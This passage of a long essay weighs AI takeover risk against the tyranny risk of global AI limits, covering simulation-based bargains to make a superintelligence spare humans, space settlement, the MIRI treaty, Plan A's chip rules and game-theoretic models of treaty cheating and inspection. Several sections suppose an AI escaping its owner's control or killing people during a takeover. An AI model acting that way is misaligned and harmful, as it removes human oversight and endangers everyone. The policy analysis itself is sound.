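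But an AI that cared about us slightly might still not give us what we want. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of us together need about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing our food takes much more, but an AI that wanted only to keep some humans alive could do it with far fewer resources than leaving us the Earth would take. It might keep only a few thousand people, in an enclosure much like Hotz's zoo.

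Greenblatt and others also take seriously a stranger form of trade. People who succeeded in controlling AI could later run convincing simulations of AIs that had just taken over a planet, and reward the ones that spared its inhabitants. An AI that really had taken over could not be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. If it thinks there is a probability p of that, and the reward is a share r of what it could otherwise gain by taking everything, it should spare us when

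p × r > 4.5 × 10^-10

A one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth one-thousandth would be enough. But somebody has to survive to give the reward, so the offer is worth little if humanity nearly always loses. It also fails if the AI can tell a simulation from reality.

Both counter-replies concern what happens after a superintelligence has won. They give much less reason to think people would be safe while it is taking over. It might kill people then to stop them from interfering, long before it had any use for the last two-billionth of the sunlight.

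Hotz's departure could make Earth safer or more dangerous. If his machine obeys him, taking it away deprives everyone else of the one superintelligence that might have defended them against the next. If it doesn't obey him, they may be better off without it, as long as it doesn't come back.

### What if everyone left?

One person leaving would hardly compete with anyone for resources. The table shows how much of the Sun's output a 1,000-tonne ship would need if its owner collected the energy over ten years, and how much would be needed if all 8.2 billion of us took Hotz's advice. The calculation uses the same efficiencies as the earlier estimates for his collectors, and assumes that making antimatter wastes none of the power they supply.

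| Ship | Share of the Sun's output for one leaver | Share for 8.2 billion leavers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c, no fuel for braking | 2.3 × 10^-14 | 0.02% |
| 0.9c, no fuel for braking | 5.8 × 10^-12 | 5% |
| 0.9c, braking with antimatter | 1.05 × 10^-10 | 86% |

If people accepted slow ships, everyone could leave and nobody on Earth would notice the missing sunlight. If they all wanted to travel at 0.9c and stop at their destination, they would need most of the Sun's light for ten years. They could share rides or take turns, but those who went later would have to trust those who went first, who would by then control the collectors and might use them as a weapon.

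Settlers would have plenty of room at first. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for each person alive. But because settlers can't travel faster than light, the volume of space they can reach grows only with the cube of time, and a population that doubles every century soon outgrows it. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson argued that competition to arrive first would favour colonists who used up whatever they found to send out the next ships faster. People who wanted to settle quietly and save something for later would find that others had got there first.

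### Would scattering make humanity safer?

The case for spreading out is like the case for keeping copies of a document in several buildings. Suppose each settlement has a probability p of being wiped out this century by some local disaster, and there is also a probability s of a disaster that reaches all of them. With n settlements, the chance that everyone dies is

P = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

If each settlement has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed independently (p), and there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys them all (s), the chance of extinction is 11.8 percent with one settlement, 3 percent with two and 2.1 percent with three. No number of settlements can bring it below 2 percent. Hassabis's warning to Musk was in effect that AI belongs in s.

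Two imaginary weapons from the debate between Hotz and Leahy show the same difference. One would turn ordinary matter into an exotic kind, which might destroy a planet but leave distant ships unharmed. The other would set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. The collapse would spread at almost the speed of light, so moving to another star would only postpone death.

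One person leaving Earth would do very little to protect humanity from extinction, because one person cannot continue the species without company or a great deal of help from the superintelligence. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi estimated in 2018 that a ship bound for the nearest star would need at least 98 people to keep its population healthy over the generations. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier estimated at least 14,000.

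The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make extinction more likely. The technology used to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it, and settlements that became independent would have reasons to quarrel with Earth and with each other. He favours postponing large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future. In "Space Colonization and Suffering Risks" (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres makes a similar argument about settling other stars. Settlers would evolve into different species with different beliefs, and a government light years away could not police them. Each group would fear the others and might think it safer to attack first.

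Physics supports part of this. A projectile moving at speed v arrives only slightly later than the light from its launch. If the launch site is d light years away, the target has at most

w = d × (c/v − 1)

years of warning. A projectile fired at 0.99c from ten light years away gives 37 days, and one at 0.999c gives less than four. Negotiation would be useless, since a message and its answer would take twenty years.

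The danger to the people left behind grows with the number of leavers. If each leaver has a one-in-10,000 chance of ever attacking the Earth, one leaver is a negligible danger. With 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one attacks is 63 percent, and with a million, an attack is practically certain.

Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, replied to Torres in 2019 that this picture of endless conflict was unpersuasive. He worried more that such arguments would delay or prevent settlement, which he considers humanity's only long-term option. He is right that people cannot stay on Earth forever, but the Sun will not make the planet uninhabitable for roughly a billion years, so waiting a few centuries would hardly affect that argument. It is also unclear what distant settlers would fight about. They could find anything worth plundering closer to home, so fear would have to be the main motive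 for attacking another star.

Spreading out would also prevent any single government from ruling everyone, since people would be scattered across many stars. This advantage matters more to Hotz than to Deudney. Hotz told Leahy that mass wireheading would be worse than a great war in which everyone died, and that people who want a world government were much more likely than accelerationists to bring wireheading about. He thought many accelerationists would welcome spaceships, while federal agents would worry about losing jurisdiction and taxes. Someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as he does could reasonably accept a higher risk of war to avoid it.

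The people who stayed on Earth would bear most of that risk. A ship can change course and drift with its engines off, but Earth's orbit is predictable thousands of years ahead.

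## Would an international limit on AI require tyranny?

Hotz would rather flee than live under a worldwide limit on AI, because he doubts that people could be free under one. When Leahy said that people might coordinate well enough to stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon, Hotz answered that this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" and that he would rather die. The weapon was hypothetical, but a few minutes later he said much the same about AI, saying he expected anything that looked like a pause to turn out worse than publishing everything.

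### From fear to world government

Thiel thinks that fear of a catastrophe could itself bring about the tyranny. He told Douthat in 2025 that when people worry about a danger to all humanity, they reach for world government. To stop anyone from writing a dangerous AI, he said, such a government would have to control every computer and log every keystroke, and he wondered whether this was jumping from the frying pan into the fire. Thiel, a Christian, suggested that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Douthat replied that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. (Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.)

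The economist Bryan Caplan had made a secular version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He thought the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell partly because their leaders and subjects could see richer, freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it might last indefinitely. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

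AI makes the worry about tyranny more serious. The East German secret police needed a vast network of informers, but software could read everyone's messages with hardly any staff. A limit on AI would also have to apply everywhere, since developers could otherwise move to a country without one, and whoever enforced it would probably keep the best AI to do so.

Even Bostrom, who takes the danger from AI seriously, has considered worldwide surveillance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or have mixed effects, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. He imagines physicists discovering that anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would do it. Civilisation would survive only if governments stopped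 nearly every attempt, so Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He does not recommend this system, and warns that a despot could abuse it, but he thinks it might be better than extinction in a world where anyone could destroy a city.

Bostrom's surveillance necklace is a response to a weapon that people can make at home. If building a dangerous AI requires a warehouse full of chips, governments can monitor the warehouses without making everyone wear a necklace. The surveillance needed to enforce an AI limit therefore depends mainly on how many people could build a dangerous AI and how quickly that number grows.

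### Could people bind themselves?

Leahy thought people could agree to restrain themselves. He asked Hotz whether they could make a pact not to destroy the planet. Hotz said they could, but he thought this would work only for groups of up to about 150 people, an anthropologist's estimate of how many people one person can know well. Leahy was confident he could sign up far more. He admitted that each member would give up the freedom to build the weapon, but he thought an agreement could be restrictive without being tyrannical.

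A pact like this is voluntary only for those who sign it. One person outside it could still kill everyone, so the members would have to stop people who never agreed to it. Nozick's idea of compensating people whom a ban puts at a real disadvantage suggests fair terms for stopping them. Countries that gave up building advanced AI could then claim a share of the benefits from those that continued.

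Governments already limit chemical weapons by treaty without a world dictatorship. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries and sends international inspectors into private chemical plants. If an American owner refuses to let them in, the government has to get a warrant. The chemical industry has carried on under these rules.

The convention did lead to one strange prosecution. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The chemicals burned the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the convention, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had plainly not meant the law to cover a domestic quarrel. Libertarians can cite the case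 as evidence that officials will stretch a treaty far beyond its purpose, but an independent court stopped them. China, one of the two countries that would matter most to an AI agreement, has no court that could reliably do this.

### Predictable force

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI treaty would rest on force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he agrees with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that the state collects every tax by holding a gun to somebody's head, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the tax office won't shoot them, whereas nobody can be sure of avoiding a bandit.

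He also uses the distinction to condemn attacks on AI companies, such as the Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house. He thinks such attacks are wrong and would achieve nothing, because other researchers would replace the victim and other companies would buy the chips. He thinks stopping superintelligence requires a rule that applies everywhere, which only governments can make.

Hayek drew nearly the same distinction in *The Road to Serfdom*. He thought people were free under the rule of law because the government announced its rules beforehand, so everyone could foresee how it would use its power and plan accordingly. A libertarian who agrees with Hayek should therefore prefer a treaty with fixed, published limits to one that lets officials decide case by case.

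But predictable rules can still be oppressive. Yudkowsky mentions a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. By Pettit's test, a slave is unfree even if the master's habits are regular. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that state violence can also be capricious when officials routinely make exceptions to the written rules.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the kind of treaty he wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text, a commentary and a plan for introducing the treaty in stages. The treaty is meant to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would move their AI chips into declared data centres and let inspectors monitor them. No unmonitored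 site could hold more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would take four years to reach the limit. A company or university could keep its own small cluster without much danger that it would secretly train a large model. Almost nobody owns $500,000 worth of AI chips, so Yudkowsky calls the ban a very small addition to the list of things most people must not do.

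The treaty's restrictions on research are harder to reconcile with a free society. They would outlaw work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and much of that work consists of ideas that fit into a short paper. The US government tried a similar restriction in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later because other publications had printed much of the same information. A ban on AI research would have to cover thousands of researchers in dozens of countries, many of whom write for the public.

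As a last resort, Yudkowsky would have the coalition destroy an illegal data centre with conventional missiles. He wants governments to say so clearly in advance, since wars have started when a leader misread a vague warning, as Hitler perhaps misread Britain's promise to defend Poland in 1939. A clear warning would not make the strike lawful, however. The United Nations Charter allows countries to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that it had to act before Iraq could make a bomb, the council unanimously condemned the attack. An airstrike on a country that had never joined the treaty would face the same objection unless the council approved it, and Russia, Britain or France could veto approval even if the United States and China agreed to it.

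Some proposals rely on trade instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that an international agency certify each country's AI rules, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Refusing to sell chips to a country is much less violent than bombing it. But the paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint project, and a single project run by trusted governments is close to what Hotz fears most.

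### What Plan A would require

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed scenario called Plan A. *AI 2040*, the announcement, recommends the scenario rather than predicting it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan's rules for AI chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

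- Chip factories, their customers and data centres register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Customers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres have to meet strict standards of security against cyberattack.
- Either the United States or China can eventually halt the chips remotely.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
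- After 2030 the two countries stop large companies from training new open-weight models, though people can keep the ones they already have.

Companies must also publish the research behind their models. Alexander hopes this would prevent a monopoly, because any company with as much compute could build a comparable AI. The group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

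The plan would let AI keep advancing until the mid-2030s. As Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities until AIs matched the most gifted humans. The governments would then pause the increases and use those AIs to work on alignment. If the forecasts are right, economic growth would be faster than most accelerationists now predict.

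### How large is the cost to freedom?

Alexander argues that people who call such a limit a surveillance state have not compared it with ordinary regulation. Makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax already must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but most people hardly notice the system.

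The comparison is useful but less reassuring than he suggests, because in many states police can also search the prescription databases, often without a warrant. Officials tend to seek out records that the government collected for other purposes, and police would be much more interested in what people have asked an AI than in their prescriptions.

Alexander estimates three drawbacks of a limit. The first is that regulation of AI chips would rise from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. He admits in a footnote that this rests on three informal guesses: 40th to 75th (his own), 20th to 95th (a chip expert's), and 60th to 97th (from Anthropic's Claude Fable model). All three guesses imply a large increase, but they differ on how regulated the industry is now. The percentile also measures the burden on chip companies, not the effect on the privacy of people who use AI.

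He thinks the rules might raise chip prices by a few percent. Since the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year, a 5 percent increase would delay buyers by only seven weeks.

The second drawback is a possible limit on consumer hardware. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But on current trends, Alexander expects the world's consumer computing power to double in the mid-2030s. If production were on course to reach that level, governments might tax or cap production until manufacturers could design chips that can't train AI.

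Chips like that may be difficult to make. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with a limit on how fast they could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had a program that restored full speed on nearly all of them. Restricting the physical connections between chips would be harder to undo, but would also slow down some other work that uses several chips at once.

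The third drawback is losing new open-weight models, which Alexander considers a real loss. He thinks it might happen anyway, since a company that spends $10 billion on a model in 2030 may not want to give it away, and governments are already worried about hacking. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a milder policy of deciding how openly to release each model based on its risks. They point out that users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Their tiered system would still allow weaker open models, but not the powerful one Hotz wants at home.

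Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced strict chip rules in January 2026 and that hardly anyone complained. Chipmakers selling certain chips to China have to identify their customers, certify the customers' security and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The example is a fair criticism of people who call any such paperwork tyranny. But those rules apply to particular exports, while Plan A would cover nearly every AI chip in the world.

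His estimate covers only the chip rules, but *Introducing Plan A* also describes two measures that go much further. The participating countries would confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that they all monitor, to stop people from using AI to make new weapons. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that AIs were aligned, governments would give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide ordinary policy. These measures are a stronger reason to fear a permanent world government than registering chip factories is.

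### Can inspectors leave private conversations alone?

Yudkowsky compares his proposed treaty to the control of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, among others, argued that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. So far there has been neither a world government nor a nuclear war. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without making demands on ordinary people.

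But uranium has only two major uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the power station and ignore the millions of people who use its electricity, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb out of electricity. An AI chip can help design a drug, write a love letter or train a more dangerous AI, and these may look much the same from outside the data centre. How much inspectors would need to know depends on the rule they are enforcing.

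| Rule | What inspectors need to know | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the number of chips | Where the chips are | Chip owners |
| A cap on the size of training runs | How much computing went into each model | AI developers |
| A ban on using AI for forbidden work | What people ask the AI to do | Everyone who uses AI |

Engineers have some ideas for enforcing the first two rules without exposing much else. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and an inspector could check whether the recorded training would produce the saved copy. This would let the developer prove the size of the training run without publishing the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to check some AI agreements,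 though he expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-guided weapons.

No comparable method exists for the third rule. Nobody has yet found a way to detect every dangerous request while keeping all harmless ones private, and some requests are dangerous only because of what the person plans to do with the answer. Plan A needs some monitoring of requests, because a secret project could otherwise use legally available AIs for its research.

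*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, objects that the plan's monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, in readable form. Plan A promises "zero data retention", meaning that companies would not store customers' conversations. But according to the essay, at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, or one for every 82,000 people, could offer consumers a full guarantee of this, and only with comparatively weak models. The equivalent of another 100 million chips could offer a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If people come to run their businesses and political campaigns with AI, governments would have access to nearly all of that activity too.

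Alexander answers that companies already read private conversations. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. A reader of the critical essay added that the American government can already obtain conversations from commercial AI services. Another reader replied that the government normally has to demand particular records and give a reason, so built-in access would be a substantial change. Someone who distrusts both companies and governments can currently run an open-weight model on their own machine, but under Plan A they would have to use an old one.

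Putting monitoring equipment in the network has a troubling precedent. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed that the company had split its fibre-optic cables in San Francisco to send a copy of the traffic to a room controlled by the National Security Agency. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress protected the telephone companies from most of the lawsuits.

Better technology could reduce the problem, but it isn't ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by Plan A's own assessment, many of the systems it needs do not exist. Researchers have not started or are behind on some of the tasks, including preventing the monitoring equipment from leaking secrets. If governments signed an agreement before this work was done, they would have to choose between weak inspections and intrusive ones.

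### How long could the rules stay narrow?

Watching data centres is enough only while training a dangerous AI requires one. Chips are getting cheaper, and programmers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year and software becomes k times as efficient each year, a training run that costs C₀ today will cost, after t years,

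C = C₀ × (0.7 / k)^t

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that software had been improving almost threefold a year. The table uses an illustrative cost of $1 billion to train a dangerous model today.

| Years from now | Software improves threefold a year | Improves 1.5-fold a year | Stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $13 million | $100 million | $340 million |
| 5 | $700,000 | $22 million | $170 million |
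| 10 | $480 | $500,000 | $28 million |

At the rate in the first column, inspectors would initially have to watch a few large companies, then thousands of firms and universities, and after ten years almost everyone with a computer. That would bring us much closer to Bostrom's necklace. MIRI's allowance of 16 chips would also have to shrink, because after three years at this rate, 16 chips could do in less than two months what would take them four years today.

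The first column is probably too pessimistic, because some improvements help only very large models and a cap on compute would leave researchers less compute for experiments. But Alexander concedes in *Introducing Plan A* that deals like this become impossible once academic equipment can train a dangerous AI, and that preventing this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". This is one reason the plan is designed to finish within a decade or two.

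Slowing progress in AI software creates a conflict between freedoms. MIRI would restrict research, which delays the need to monitor small computers but limits what scientists may study and publish. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which protects inquiry and makes a monopoly less likely but also helps anyone with a hidden cluster.

### Who would hold the controls?

A treaty between America and China would not create the world government that Caplan feared. The two countries would remain rivals, with separate armies and very different political systems, and Chinese citizens could still see how Americans lived.

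The other countries would have less protection. Alexander describes them as observers who sort of vote but don't really. In the scenario, a dispute over a new training method ends with the American president and Xi Jinping bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other on the phone. Of their two countries, only the United States elects its government, and it has only about 4 percent of the world's population. By Pettit's standard, nearly everyone else would live under rules they could not control. Kokotajlo replied to the critical essay that even this loosely structured arrangement would be better than the present one, in which a few companies set the pace.

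A harder problem is that governments could adopt the controls without the safeguards. They could ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research, which Alexander himself worries about, or install the monitoring equipment and abandon zero data retention. One reader of the critical essay argued that every plan for sharing power has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they will always prefer that version.

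Governments have sometimes accepted real limits on themselves, so "always" is too strong. But the reader is right about the incentives. The United States and China would each check that the other was not training a forbidden AI, because the other's cheating would endanger it, but neither would have much reason to check whether the other was reading its own citizens' conversations.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with far more private use of AI. If he is right, governments could drop two of the features libertarians most dislike and still slow down superintelligence. The remote shutdown could also be made safer. Under Plan A, either government could use it, but Buterin's version would need signatures from three international bodies and could not single out one company.

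### When is the risk worth taking?

Suppose that a limit on AI lowers the chance of human extinction by e and raises the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny by t. If such a tyranny would be v times as bad as extinction, and we ignore the limit's other costs, it is worth having when

e > v × t

If a limit lowered the risk of extinction by three percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny by one, it would be worthwhile unless tyranny were more than three times as bad as everyone dying.

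The values of e and t are matters of fact, although nobody can measure them yet. They depend on how likely superintelligence is to kill people, how cheaply someone could train it, and whether inspectors can do their work without reading private messages. Engineers could make progress on the last two within a few years.

How high to set v is a moral question, and Hotz sets it unusually high, since he considers mass wireheading worse than a war that kills everyone. Many people who have lived under dictatorships were glad to be alive, and some saw the regime fall, whereas extinction would leave nobody to see things improve. Hotz is entitled to prefer death to submission. But refusing a limit would also endanger billions of people who would rather live, just as imposing one would bind people who agree with him.

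Kokotajlo and Alexander would deny that t is positive. They expect an uncontrolled race to give one company, or the government that takes it over, more power than anyone has ever had. If they are right, a well-designed limit would make tyranny less likely, and even someone who thought tyranny a hundred times worse than extinction would have reason to support the limit.

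## Would rival states and companies keep an agreement?

A limit on AI makes people safer only if the governments and companies that accept it also keep it. Many opponents of a limit doubt that China would. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on how countries could check what each other's AI chips are doing, quotes his reply.

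### Would restraint hand victory to China?

A superintelligence might give the first country to build it a decisive lead in war and commerce. China's government already censors and watches its citizens, so a libertarian who fears tyranny has good reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one. China would also find it easier to cheat on an agreement, because journalists, courts and unhappy employees would probably expose a secret project in the United States, while few people in China could safely do the same.

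How much America can restrain AI development without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Scott Alexander, who helped to write Plan A, estimated that lead in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay that divides the race into compute, models and applications. He put the American lead in compute at about ten to one, equivalent to one to two years. He thought China planned to follow closely in models and win on applications by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and drones while America's best models answered questions from data centres.

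America's lead in chips seems to have lasted. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under an American licence, because China was trying to build its own. Bessent favours tight export controls, so he is not neutral. The gap in models looks smaller than Alexander estimated. GLM-5.3, the Chinese open model, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in computer security this autumn.

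Alexander then estimates the cost of safety laws. The bills he considers would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He puts the testing at about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

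*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a 2 percent increase in cost sets a developer back by about five days.

Selling chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large direct sales of advanced chips could cut that to about twice as much. He complains that some people who oppose safety laws because of China also support those sales. The government has since restricted one way Chinese companies get access to chips abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires licences to ship advanced chips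 to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, where Chinese companies had been using them in rented data centres.

Safety laws might even help America in the AI race. Alexander points out that California's law makes developers describe how they protect their models from theft, which should make it harder for Chinese spies to steal the models and for AIs to escape.

Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 percent is the weakest part of the case, because he treats safety work only as an expense. A rule that makes researchers wait for approval between experiments slows everything that follows. If rules slowed American research by 10 percent and China kept up its present pace, a six-month American lead would last five years. That is still a long time, and nothing in the bills Alexander discusses seems likely to slow research so much.

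But these laws only require disclosure. If the United States alone stopped training new models for six months, as the 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to do, it could lose most of its lead. The argument from China is therefore strong against a halt by one country but weak against the safety laws American legislators have passed. Most people who want a halt want both countries to stop together, so their proposal depends on whether either would cheat.

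### Prisoners and stag hunters

Hotz and Yudkowsky argued in 2023 about whether superintelligences could solve a version of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma. In it, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hotz said superintelligences could never prove to each other that they would cooperate, so they would betray one another forever. He welcomed this because it would stop them from uniting against people. Yudkowsky thought they would have a strong reason to find a solution and would be clever enough to find one.

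In 2014, Yudkowsky and five colleagues published a partial solution. They showed that if two programs can read each other's code, each can prove that the other will cooperate, and then cooperate safely. But each program has to verify that the code it reads is the code the other is running. Governments face a harder version of this problem, since nobody can read a president's intentions. Inspectors solve part of it by checking what a government is doing.

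People also cooperate without proof when they expect to deal with each other again, because cheating can bring retaliation later. That threat has held many trade agreements together. It may work less well for superintelligence, since a government might believe that the winner of the race to build it would never face retaliation.

Rivals deciding whether to adopt safe practices may be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, treats the decision this way, though it treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Each prefers the stag and will wait for it if confident that the other is waiting too. Rivals in a stag hunt therefore need reassurance rather than the threat of punishment needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

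### When does cheating pay?

An illustrative model shows what separates the two cases. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth R to a government. If it cheats, the others detect this in time to stop it with probability q, and it pays a cost F. If they don't, its project ends in disaster with probability p, for instance because the AI escapes control, and it loses L. Otherwise it wins the race and gains W. The government does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

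R ≥ (1 − q)[(1 − p)W − pL] − qF

With the invented values R = 10, W = 50, L = 100, p = 0.5 and F = 20, in arbitrary units, an undetected cheater can expect 25 − 50 = −25, which is worse than restraint. A detected cheater loses less, because the penalty is only 20, but that is still worse than restraint, so the agreement holds at any value of q. This is a stag hunt, in which a government that is confident its rival will keep the agreement has no reason to cheat.

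Now suppose the person who decides believes that he could escape from Earth if things went wrong, and that this would cut his loss from 100 to 20. He expects to gain 25 − 10 = 15 by cheating undetected, which is more than the 10 he gets from restraint. The agreement now holds only if

10 ≥ 15(1− q) − 20q

or q ≥ 1/7. The belief has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors who could have stayed at home must now catch at least one cheater in seven. If he also thinks that he could leave before most of the punishment reached him, so that F falls to 5, they must catch one in four.

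The belief has this effect even if it is false, because people decide whether to cheat based on what they expect to happen. If he is wrong about the ship, his real loss is still 100, the same as everyone else's. A bunker in New Zealand or a settlement on Mars could tempt him to cheat in the same way.

A whole country can't leave Earth, but its president might hope to, and so might the owner of an AI company. They may overlook that if the disaster is an AI that no longer obeys its owner, the AI will not build him a ship. Escape would help only in disasters that leave the owner in control of the AI, such as a war over it. Convincing powerful people of this would make an agreement easier to enforce and would cost much less than inspecting data centres.

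The results depend even more on p, the chance of disaster:

| Chance that an undetected project ends in disaster | Detection needed if disaster costs 100 | Detection needed if the cheater expects to lose only 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 14% |
| 20% | 25% | 46% |
| 10% | 45% | 52% |
| 1% | 56% | 57% |

Believing that escape is possible matters most to people who take the danger seriously. A way out makes almost no difference to a leader who thinks the risk is 1 percent, because he hardly expects a disaster, and inspectors would have to catch more than half of all attempts to cheat to deter him. If two governments both think superintelligence would probably kill them, their agreement could survive with poor inspections. Evidence of the danger can therefore partly replace inspectors, as long as both governments believe it.

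Companies in one country are easier to hold to a limit than countries are, because a court can fine them or shut them down. If no law required the limit, rivals that agreed to slow down might break American competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The more companies there are, the greater the chance that at least one cheats. If each of ten companies has a 5 percent chance of cheating undetected, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent.

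### How could anyone check?

Inspectors would start by counting a data centre's AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving every chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors can confirm that all the right ones are there. They can then compare the electricity the site uses with what those chips should need. By a rough estimate, an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them should use about 140 megawatts. If the owner had secretly added 10,000 more, the site would use about 14 megawatts more than expected.

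Electricity use doesn't show what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would add measurements of heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model requires much more communication between chips than using a finished one to answer questions.

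A careful cheater would use an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends looking for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images, the records of companies that supply cooling and power equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings. It acknowledges that much of this would fail if someone could train a dangerous model on thousands of scattered consumer devices. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, since financial records and informers can reveal a scattered project, and finding one site may expose the rest. It concludes that no single method would catch a determined government, but several together could.

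In the model, if five methods each had a 15 percent chance of catching a cheater and failed independently, together they would have a 56 percent chance, enough for nearly every case in the table. But their failures might not be independent. A data centre inside a mountain with its own power station might escape the satellites, the meters and the inspectors at once.

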